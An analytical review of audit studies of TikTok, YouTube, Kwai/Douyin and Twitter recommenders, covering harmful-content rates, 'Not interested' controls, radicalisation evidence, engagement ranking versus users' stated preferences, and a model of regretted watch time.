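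In the first phase, the accounts only scrolled. The share of harmful videos was about 23 per cent at every age in France, while in Sweden it rose from 24 per cent at age 13 to 38 per cent at 19. Italy had the highest share at every age, up to 48.6 per cent at 19. In the second phase, the accounts also searched for words related to harm, such as "casino" or "blood" in the local language. Between 35 and 56 per cent of the search results were harmful, but afterwards the share of harmful videos in the feeds returned to roughly its earlier level. Searching without watching much seems to have had no lasting effect, at least within the five days of the test.

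These rates come from a sample of about 5,200 videos, which an AI model labelled. To check the model, the researchers compared it with native speakers on 300 videos and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.42. If the people and the model each called half the videos harmful, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance and on 71 per cent at this kappa, which leaves a lot of disagreement for a study about rates. When the researchers corrected for the model's known errors, their estimate for 40-year-olds in France rose to about 49 per cent, above the corrected figure for Italy, although none of the uncorrected French rates had been higher than 32.4 per cent. The scrolling phase had about 150 labelled videos for each age and country, so sampling adds a margin of error of about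 eight percentage points either way around Italy's 48.6 per cent.

"Harmful" is also a broad category here. The most common type was sexually suggestive content, much of which TikTok permits for adults. More troublingly, videos in categories that TikTok prohibits for everyone were no rarer in the younger accounts' feeds, and their highest share, 15.1 per cent, was in the feeds of the 13-year-olds' accounts in Sweden.

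Italy had the highest rate of harmful videos because of those that appeared only in Italy, 41.7 per cent of which the model labelled harmful. Among videos that also appeared in another country, those in the Italian feeds were no more harmful than those in the French or Swedish ones. Either Italian users upload more harmful material or TikTok removes less of it, and nobody outside the company can tell which. In both cases, a recommender could produce the higher rate without favouring harmful videos.

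Saffari and Pierri call their findings upper-bound claims about what the recommender can serve, because simple programs lack the varied behaviour of real people. They are right that the figures don't estimate what a typical teenager sees. But "upper bound" is too reassuring, because the accounts skipped every video, and a teenager who watched the harmful ones to the end might well get more of them.

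Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, found much lower rates on two Chinese apps, Kwai and Douyin, which is TikTok's sister app. Their accounts imitated teenagers and collected 168,165 videos from ordinary feeds in July, October and December 2025. A classifier flagged 6.11 per cent of the videos as potentially harmful, and just over half of those videos sexualised children. The accounts' stated age, gender or location hardly affected the rate.

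The figure is so much lower partly because the researchers counted only harmful videos that feature or target teenagers, while Saffari and Pierri also counted gambling, alcohol and suggestive videos involving adults. The results also depended on when the team measured them. In July, two accounts that the team followed had rates of 14.64 and 12.92 per cent. China began a crackdown on content that harms minors in September, and by October the rates had fallen to 2.90 and 3.14 per cent.

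Those low rates are uncertain because the classifier wrongly flagged 3.43 per cent of harmless videos in testing. At that rate, it would flag 3.43 per cent of a feed with nothing harmful in it, which is more than it flagged for either account in October. It probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary feeds than on the test videos, but we can't tell how many of the videos it flagged in October were actually harmful. However, a constant error rate could not explain a fall from about 14 to 3 per cent. The crackdown is the most likely cause, although the researchers had no comparable accounts that it didn't affect.

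Their most striking claim is that reading comments alone can fill a feed with harmful videos. On 6 December one account opened the comments under more than 50 harmful videos, and the next day 50.68 per cent of its recommendations were harmful. But the rate was already 32.16 per cent on the day of the test, up from about 4 per cent in October, and the study reports no control account. Something else may have raised the rate before the comments could have had much effect.

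In Youth Mode, a restricted version of both apps, the classifier found no harmful videos among the 8,551 that the accounts received. The platforms can evidently supply a feed without such material, but many teenagers don't want it. In the team's survey of 683 Chinese pupils, 41.5 per cent of those aged 12 to 13 and 30.6 per cent of those aged 16 to 17 used Youth Mode. Most of the others thought it was unnecessary or dull.

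### Telling TikTok to stop

Someone who is tired of a subject can skip the videos or press "Not interested", which TikTok hides in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues tested both methods in the phone app. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, which they called clones, and checked that the clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's. They could then treat the clones differently and compare the results, which is impossible with a real person.

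In a first test, all the clones had a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the next recommendations for clones that kept watching them, 16 per cent for clones that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75 per cent for clones that pressed "Not interested", which was close to the share for an account with no history. The clones that pressed the button had watched the video first, so this explicit signal outweighed the implicit signal of watching.

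The researchers then did 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten runs, but the difference was not significant in the other five. The results may have varied by chance, or because TikTok placed the accounts in different product tests, as New York alleges it did with its reset tool.

After 200 videos, some of the accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a twin that kept objecting. This happened in 11 of 15 runs where the account had objected by skipping videos and in five of 15 where it had used "Not interested". Someone trying to give up betting could therefore undo much of the effort by watching a few betting videos again.

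It does not show that TikTok remembered the old interest, because any account that watches betting videos will tend to get more of them. To test whether the history mattered, the researchers would have needed a new account that started watching betting videos at the same time. They also did not test an account that stopped objecting without watching again, so the topic's return can't be attributed to the end of the objections alone.

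The earlier YouTube study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, reached a similar result with data from August 2022. Its accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics and then tried one way to stop YouTube recommending that topic. "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations on average from the homepage, which relies mainly on a viewer's history. No control had a significant effect on the suggestions beside the video being played, which are based mainly on that video.

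Real users may have a different experience. The YouTube study describes a 2022 field test in which volunteers pressed a "Stop Recommending" button that secretly triggered one of YouTube's own controls, of which "Don't recommend channel" worked best. People press such buttons irregularly and may watch similar videos an hour later, whereas a program presses them every time. Automated accounts are therefore better for testing what a button can do, but its usual effect is better measured with volunteers.

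### A guaranteed limit on unwanted videos

Neither platform promises how much pressing "Not interested" will change a user's recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that would let a user ask for, say, at most 2 per cent unwanted videos and get a statistical guarantee. The method uses conformal risk control, which adjusts a system on past cases so that its average error on new ones stays below a chosen limit.

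The recommender gives every candidate video a score, and the method removes all those below a threshold λ. A higher threshold removes more videos. To set it, the engineers take records from n past users and calculate, for each possible threshold, the average share of recommended videos that these users flagged as unwanted. With R(λ) for that average and α for the limit, they pick the lowest threshold for which

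n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term is a safety margin in case the next user flags everything. If the limit is 2 per cent and there are 99 past users, their average can be at most about 1.0 per cent. With 999 past users it can be 1.9 per cent, because one extreme user has less effect on a larger group's average. The method works with any recommender and needs no retraining.

It guarantees that the expected share of flagged videos for a new user will not exceed α, but this is an average across users. If one person in 100 got only unwanted videos and the other 99 got none, the average would be 1 per cent and the system would meet a 2 per cent limit, even though that one person could be among those who most need protection.

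The guarantee also assumes that new users and videos resemble the old ones and that people's dislikes stay the same. A sudden trend or a recommender that changes people's tastes would weaken the guarantee.

Strict limits on unwanted content can leave too few videos to fill the screen, so De Toni and colleagues add videos that the person has already seen and did not flag. They tested this on 2022 records from Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai. The method stayed within the limits as long as it reused only videos that the person had played for some time. Without that condition it failed, because people flagged some videos only at the second showing. In all versions, recommendations became less accurate as the limit got stricter, and removing all unwanted content meant removing or replacing the entire list. The researchers have not tried the method on live users, who may not enjoy the repeats.

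I would worry most about the people who never press the button.

The method counts a video as unwanted only if somebody flags it, but just 29 per cent of the Kuaishou users flagged anything during the month. Of those who did, 60 per cent flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. A teenager who watches hundreds of sad videos without flagging any would appear to have no complaints, and the method might reuse those videos as safe replacements.

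### Viewers without a motive

An automated account follows a programmed rule about which videos to watch, so an audit that uses one can show how the feed responds to watch times, but not whether the feed serves or exploits the person watching. For example, a program might play every video about depression to the end, and its feed might fill with them. A trainee counsellor and someone who feels worse with each video could produce the same watch times.

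Even realistic automated accounts can't show what viewers want. Researchers can make an account replay a real person's viewing history, but the history doesn't record why the person watched each video. They can also program the account to press "Not interested" at set points, which tests whether the button works but doesn't show that anyone wanted the videos to stop.

Real complaints contain some of the missing evidence. De Toni and colleagues compared videos that Kuaishou users had flagged with videos they had not, and found that viewing patterns were much the same. Users skipped many videos of both kinds almost immediately and watched others to the end. They played in full some videos that they had asked not to see, and a program that copied only their watch times would have reported these videos as interests.

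## YouTube and political extremism: the viewer's choices or the recommender's

Researchers can replay a real person's viewing history and compare what that person watched next with what YouTube would have recommended. They developed this method to settle an argument about political extremism on YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful instruments of radicalisation. If she was right, the recommender was leading people to extremist videos they would not otherwise have watched. Alternatively, people who already wanted such videos were using YouTube to find them.

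### What comments and links could show

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, made the first large attempt to measure political radicalisation on the site. They sorted channels into three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views, the "alt-lite" entertained white supremacist ideas but rejected the label, and the "alt-right" promoted those ideas openly. They also included media channels for comparison, for a total of 349 channels, 330,925 videos and more than 72 million comments.

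The researchers couldn't see what people watched, so they tracked where people commented. Among the people they could follow, about 12 per cent of those who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017 later commented on an alt-right video, compared with at most 5 per cent of those who had commented only on media channels. About 40 per cent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels. Few of them were there to argue, since only five of the 900 comments the team read criticised the video.

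The movement between groups therefore looks real, but the comments don't show what caused it. A viewer might have clicked a recommendation or followed a link from a forum. Hosts from these groups also often debated one another, so a viewer might have discovered an extremist as a guest on a favourite show. The later comment would look the same in each case.

To examine the recommender itself, the team collected over 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who followed them at random for five steps. About one in 25 simulated viewers who started from an alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's channel recommendations, a feature it shut down that year, came across an alt-right channel. With video recommendations, the figure was about one in 2,000. The recommendations were not personalised, and nobody knew how many people followed them. The researchers said they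 could make no bold claims about the recommender's role.

### Replaying a real viewer's history

To measure the recommender's effect, we need to compare what a person watched with what they would have watched if they had responded differently to its recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built this comparison from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Nielsen, a market research company, had tracked their desktop computers from October 2021 to December 2022.

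The researchers cut the records into sequences of 120 videos and selected 125 "focal users". Of these, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right channels to varying degrees. Far-right histories made up 1.12 per cent of all sequences, so a random sample would have contained hardly any.

For each focal user, four logged-in accounts first played the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. The control account then played the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The second account always played the top "Up next" suggestion, the third picked at random from the first 30 suggestions beside the video, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The team aimed to run everything three times to allow for chance.

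Each video got a partisanship score according to its channel. Zero is neutral, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The researchers counted anything from 0.16 upwards as far right. They then calculated

preference = score of the real person's videos − score of the recommended videos

A positive result means that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. On average the result was positive for all three ways of following recommendations, most clearly on the homepage. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. For someone whose first 60 videos included 40 from the far right and 20 from the centre, the published regression for "Up next" predicts a gap of

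0.029 + 40 × 0.003 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.129

or about one and a half standard deviations. By this measure, the recommender had a moderating effect on the most partisan viewers. Nor did the gap change much over the 60 steps, and histories from the far left gave similar results.

A second experiment tested what happens when someone's taste changes. Accounts replayed 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos, the suggestions beside the player matched those a centrist would get, however long the earlier history was. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change. Someone who has turned away from these channels may therefore keep seeing them when they open the site.

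These results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its recommender to show fewer videos that nearly break its rules. Nobody outside the company can rerun the older version, so the experiment can't refute claims about earlier years. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

"Preference" also partly reflects the recommender's influence, because a real person's history already includes videos that YouTube recommended and the person clicked. The experiment compares a person who chooses with the recommender's help to an account that watches whatever is recommended, so it doesn't compare YouTube with and without a recommender.

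### Automated followers and real browsers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found more cause for concern. They trained 100,000 automated accounts, with leanings from very left to very right, on 100 political videos each, then had them follow "Up next" for 20 steps. The share of recommendations from channels already listed as problematic rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then fell. In total, 36.1 per cent of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

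The last figure is less alarming than it sounds beside the other two, because small chances accumulate over many steps. A 2 per cent chance at each of 20 steps would affect about a third of accounts (1 − 0.98²⁰). The lists were also broad, with categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside white nationalism and the QAnon conspiracy theory.

The videos hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right), the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft, claimed that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity and bases its argument on the problematic channels instead.

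These accounts accepted every suggestion, which few people do. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Six per cent watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 per cent, or about seven people, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on such channels. Nearly half of the visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube.

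Chen and colleagues then tested for rabbit holes in the sense of moves to more extreme content, adding one condition at a time. They used "alternative" for channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

| Condition | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| It was a more extreme type than the channel they were on | 5.4% | 0.07% |
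| They did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Three per cent of 200 million viewers would still be 6 million people. The final condition also excludes anyone who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound and add that the people most open to these videos may have been radicalised before 2019.

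Their data also suggest why the recommender can look moderate in one study and worrying in another. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 41.1 per cent led to other extremist videos, whereas such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream ones. If 70 per cent of what a man watches is extremist and 40 per cent of his recommendations are, the recommender is moderate compared with his own viewing, but it offers him far more extremism than most people see. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with users' own viewing. That is the right comparison for estimating what the recommender adds to a person's current habits, but it takes those habits as given.

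### The amplification paradox

Following recommendations appears to lead to extreme videos, yet recommendations account for only a small share of views of them. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) call this the amplification paradox and use a simulation to offer an explanation in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*.

They created 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The extreme topics had fewer videos and appealed strongly to a small number of users. For each user, the recommender found the ten other users with the most similar viewing histories and suggested 20 videos based only on what those ten had watched.

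When users picked from the suggestions at random, they saw more and more extreme videos. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. Far-right videos made up 12.5 per cent of the catalogue, so the first figure is close to chance. When users picked according to how much they valued each video, they watched extreme topics less, on average, than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

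Two viewers shown the same suggestions can differ greatly in how often they choose far-right videos. Suppose a list contains 16 centrist videos and four from the far right. A viewer who picks at random chooses a far-right video 20 per cent of the time. For a viewer who is ten times as likely to pick any given centrist video as any given far-right one, the probability is 4 / (4 + 16 × 10), or 2.4 per cent. The choice then enters the viewer's history and influences the next list.

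The model contains only popularity and overlapping audiences, with nothing specific to politics, so its designers expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry. They present it as a possible explanation, tested with one set of parameters, and acknowledge that it leaves out the recommender's effect on viewers' tastes.

It also assumes that viewers choose what they watch. A toddler watching on autoplay, or an adult who has fallen asleep with the videos running, behaves more like the random follower. Audits that follow every suggestion reflect these viewers better than they do the typical adult, whose viewing they reflect poorly.

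### How the design of an audit changes the answer

Some of the disagreement comes from technical decisions in audit design that look minor. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, trained accounts on 32 videos that were either obscure or popular, then started each from an obscure or a popular video. The starting video influenced the later recommendations much more than the training did. Auditors who give their accounts different histories but start them all from the same video may therefore conclude that YouTube hardly personalises its recommendations. This also fits how quickly the suggestions beside the player adapted to a centrist's history.

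Accounts are expensive to create, so many auditors stay logged out and rely on browser cookies to let YouTube recognise the viewer. Chandio and colleagues considered this a workable substitute. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in trials that logging out changed how recommendations matched the viewing history, so they used more than 150 Google accounts. Audits also disagree about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues, whose accounts were logged out, found a bias to the right, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a study that used 360 logged-in accounts, found a bias to the left. The two studies also classified videos differently, so their disagreement can't be attributed to login status alone.

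Sessions that start without any viewing history show what YouTube recommends when it has no data on the viewer. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 such sessions in YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. Among politicians, those of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, and autoplay maintained that visibility. The researchers call this a structural bias. It can't come from the viewer's own history, but other people's viewing might explain it. If these politicians publish more videos or attract larger audiences, a recommender based on co-viewing will show them more often, even to a new viewer.

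Replaying only a person's YouTube history may also leave out something that affects recommendations, because Google can track visits to other websites that use its services. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tested this. After accounts visited news articles in a browser that allows tracking, their recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a measure of textual similarity. There was no such rise in a browser that blocks tracking. The effect is tiny, and the result is preliminary and comes from 100 accounts.

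Results from YouTube's main site may not carry over to Shorts. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election, and found that the recommendations soon drifted towards entertainment rather than deeper into politics. That might frustrate someone who wanted the news.

*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) tested software that moves harmful videos to the bottom of the list before an automated account picks one. The account then watches fewer of them, which changes the history YouTube learns from. In one comparison over 30 rounds, the homepage's share of harmful videos rose by 0.6 percentage points without the software and fell by 0.9 points with it. Replacing harmful videos with harmless ones worked less reliably, and the effects on "Up next"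 were weaker. Most of the reduction was in videos involving physical harm, so the test provides little evidence about political extremism.

### When following a taste still does harm

Hosseinmardi and colleagues may be right that YouTube now mostly follows its viewers' tastes, but the recommender could still do harm if its earlier recommendations helped to create those tastes.

Suppose a man's viewing would have scored 0.02 for partisanship if he had never seen a recommendation. YouTube recommends some far-right channels, he subscribes, and two years later his viewing scores 0.20. Accounts that copy his history and then follow only recommendations score 0.10. Under the counterfactual method, the difference of 0.10 counts as his preference, and the recommender appears to moderate his viewing. But an experiment that starts from his present history can't detect that recommendations raised his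 score by 0.18 over the two years.

How often this happens is uncertain, and the best short-term evidence suggests that recommendations change viewing more easily than opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each next video from four suggestions. Some participants got lists in which three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, while others got evenly split lists.

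The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose a liberal video 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives did so 12 points less often. Most comparisons showed no detectable effect on opinions, and the clearest exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among moderates, the side taken by the first video affected opinions more than the slant of the later suggestions did. The videos could evidently persuade people, but one extra video from the same side on each list had little further effect.

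Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on small vulnerable groups. Opinions about candidates may also be easier to change. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) tested 1,463 American voters on another imitation of YouTube and reported that ordering videos to favour one candidate could shift opinions and voting preferences.

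Users seem to adapt only partly to a changed feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) estimated how much users adjust what they share when a platform shows them different posts. The estimate was 0.16 on a scale from 0 (they go on sharing what they see as before) to 1 (they adapt fully). Simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) suggest that repeated recommendations could have a slower effect, narrowing the range of things each person consumes over time, however heavily people rely on recommendations. This result depends on the model's rules, and real viewers might behave differently.

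In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support groups that break the law or use violence for a cause. They compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 who had not. The first group watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance. When the level of anger in their favoured channels' new videos changed, the level in what they watched tended to change similarly a few days later, and the reverse was also true.

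This suggests that video makers influence demand as well as respond to it, but it is weak evidence of causation. News events such as the invasion of Ukraine could make both producers and viewers angrier. The researchers also ran 24 tests of whether producers or viewers changed first and reported the best time lag for each, so some of the six significant results may be due to chance. The study didn't record recommendations, so it can't show how these viewers found the channels.

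A taste for certain videos can also be a vulnerability, whatever created it. Chen and colleagues found that hostility towards women, measured in 2018, predicted who would watch extremist channels in 2020. Their model predicts 0.08 minutes of viewing a week for people with the lowest hostility score and 51 minutes for those with the highest. Researchers who replayed these viewers' histories would count those minutes as preference. Some of the viewers would endorse all the time they spent watching. Others may be lonely or humiliated, and drawn to videos that give them somebody to blame. Caleb Cain, an American who has described being radicalised through YouTube, later spoke about it as something that had gone wrong, but his viewing history at the time would probably have looked like a clear preference.

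YouTube could study how tastes form by randomly assigning some consenting adults to less personalised recommendations for a year and surveying all participants' views before and after. To learn about the people most at risk, it would have to enrol many new users, because earlier recommendations may already have influenced those with a long viewing history.

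## Twitter's engagement ranking and what users say they want

Experiments that replay a viewing history assume that people preferred what they watched. Economists call this revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. A more direct test of whether a recommender serves its users is to show them what it picked and ask whether they want more of it. Their answers are stated preferences, which can contradict what the same people do. For example, Meta has found that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind.

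### Asking users about each post

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users of Twitter, now called X, this question. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects the user's own choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the two feeds comes from the ranking.

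Participants then rated all the posts, about 20 each, in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and whether the post made them feel better or worse about their own side and their opponents.

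The table gives the ranked feed's average minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean the average ranked post was angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological ones. Posts in the ranked feed were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side, and they made people feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17).

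The last row matters most for judging whether the ranking served users. Across all posts, people liked Twitter's choices very slightly more than the chronological ones, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking serves users badly in general. But they wanted the political posts it chose less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

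### A feed ranked by users' answers

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. The posts in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those Twitter's ranking chose.

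The new feed's drawback was that it reduced hostility and partisanship almost entirely by removing posts the reader disagreed with. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer posts from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as before. The new feed did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

The researchers avoided much of this problem with a small change, which was to break ties in favour of posts without hostility. Many posts tie because there are only three possible scores, so this made the feed much less hostile, and it did not show people more posts from their own side. The test had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side, which some readers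 might welcome.

### A viewer with two selves

In April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. The audit can't separate the effects of these predictions, so it doesn't test ranking by watch time. Anyone who applies its result to video platforms has to argue that it holds there too, and explain why someone would keep watching videos they don't want.

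*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how this happens. It compares a recommender to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

The model divides a viewer into an impulsive self, which reacts to the video just played, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead. What the deliberate self wants counts as the viewer's real preference. Four quantities describe a session:

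- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else the viewer could do in the time one video takes.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the probability, after each video, that the impulsive self carries on to the next one without stopping to think. The researchers call this "moreishness".

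The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Once it has had enough, the viewer still can't leave until the impulsive self lets go, which adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. The expected length of a session is therefore

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted video brings v and costs W. Each extra one brings nothing and still costs W, so

value to the viewer = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

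Sessions get longer if viewers find more that they want to watch (a higher q) or if the videos are harder to stop watching (a higher p). A higher q makes the viewer better off as long as v is greater than W, while a higher p makes the viewer worse off. A higher value per video, v, also makes the viewer better off, but it doesn't lengthen a session once it has started.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and every video lasts a minute. These two feeds then produce the same watch time:

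| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| p | 0 | 8/9 |
| Videos the viewer wanted | 10 | 2 |
| Extra videos | 0 | 8 |
| Minutes watched | 10 | 10 |
| Value to the viewer | +10 | −6 |

A system that ranks by expected minutes would give two feeds the same score if it expected the viewer to watch both for equally long, even if one was a series of repair lessons the viewer needed and the other was a stream of clips of which the viewer wanted to see only two.

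The basic model assumes that the deliberate self foresees the whole session and doesn't open the app if the expected value is negative. Feed B departs from this assumption, because a real viewer gets into it by underestimating its pull or by starting without deciding to, for instance after coming across one of its videos on another site.

Foresight limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. Suppose q stays at 0.5, so that the viewer wants two videos, while the platform gradually raises p by choosing videos that are harder to stop watching. When p is 0, the viewer watches two videos and gains 2. When p is 1/2, the viewer watches three and gains 1, and when p reaches 2/3, the viewer watches four and gains nothing. If p rises any further, the viewer stays away. Watch time in this example is therefore highest when the viewer gains nothing. The company would see steady growth, and then its heaviest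 users would suddenly delete the app.

### When maximising watch time helps

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed differs from the one that is best for the viewer, the most engaging feed must have a stronger pull than the best one, or keep the viewer wanting more for longer while giving less value per video, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough.

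They also prove that maximising engagement does almost no harm when no available video has much pull and all have similar value. Suppose the pull p is never above 0.05, the value v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed leads to sessions of ten videos, worth about 10 to the viewer. Their formula then limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 1.1. If videos with more pull are also more enjoyable, engagement and value can rise together up to a point, after which more pull only makes the viewer worse off.

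A company can't tell from watch time alone which case it is in, but it could run some tests based on the model. It could ask people how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could also interrupt the feed with a suggested break, which gives the deliberate self a chance to decide. Most viewers would then continue with feed A but leave feed B. Autoplay removes such a chance, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip probably has more pull.

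The model shows that people can watch for a long time and still regret it, but it doesn't measure how common regret is. Some evidence from other platforms suggests that the conflict is real. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

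### Can we trust what people say?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, because an inaccurate answer has no consequences for the person giving it and answers may not predict behaviour. Participants in the Twitter audit had to answer several questions about each of some 20 posts, and some may have got tired and answered carelessly. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The survey also mixed posts from both feeds at random, so fatigue should have affected answers about both feeds equally and is unlikely to have produced the main result.

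A more serious objection is that people describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. This could explain why they rejected angry political posts, and random order doesn't rule it out. But the re-ranked feed gives some evidence against it. People trying to look fair-minded would have rejected attacks on their opponents, yet these were about as common in the feed built from their answers as in Twitter's.

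People may also value things they wouldn't say they want. A voter might not ask for posts that criticise their own party, but might later be glad to have read one before an election. The deliberate self can also be wrong. Somebody who says they want lectures may benefit more from an hour of comedy after a hard day. That hour is a failure in the model only because the deliberate self's judgement is correct by definition.

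What users say they want also depends on the question they are asked. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, compared three questions about videos in a recommended feed, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The first asked whether the video matched the person's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Average answers to the third question correlated at 0.58 with those to the first and 0.63 with those to the second, so the questions overlap but are far from interchangeable.

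These objections are good reasons not to treat a survey answer as conclusive evidence of what somebody wants, but watch time has the same weakness. When the two disagree, as they did on political posts, the disagreement is evidence that something other than considered interest may be holding people's attention.

### Re-ranking live feeds

The audit compared lists of posts and did not change what people saw on Twitter. Other researchers have since used browser extensions to reorder posts in live feeds before users see them.

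*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) tested this on 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys within the feed, those who saw fewer also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale. By the end of the week, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group.

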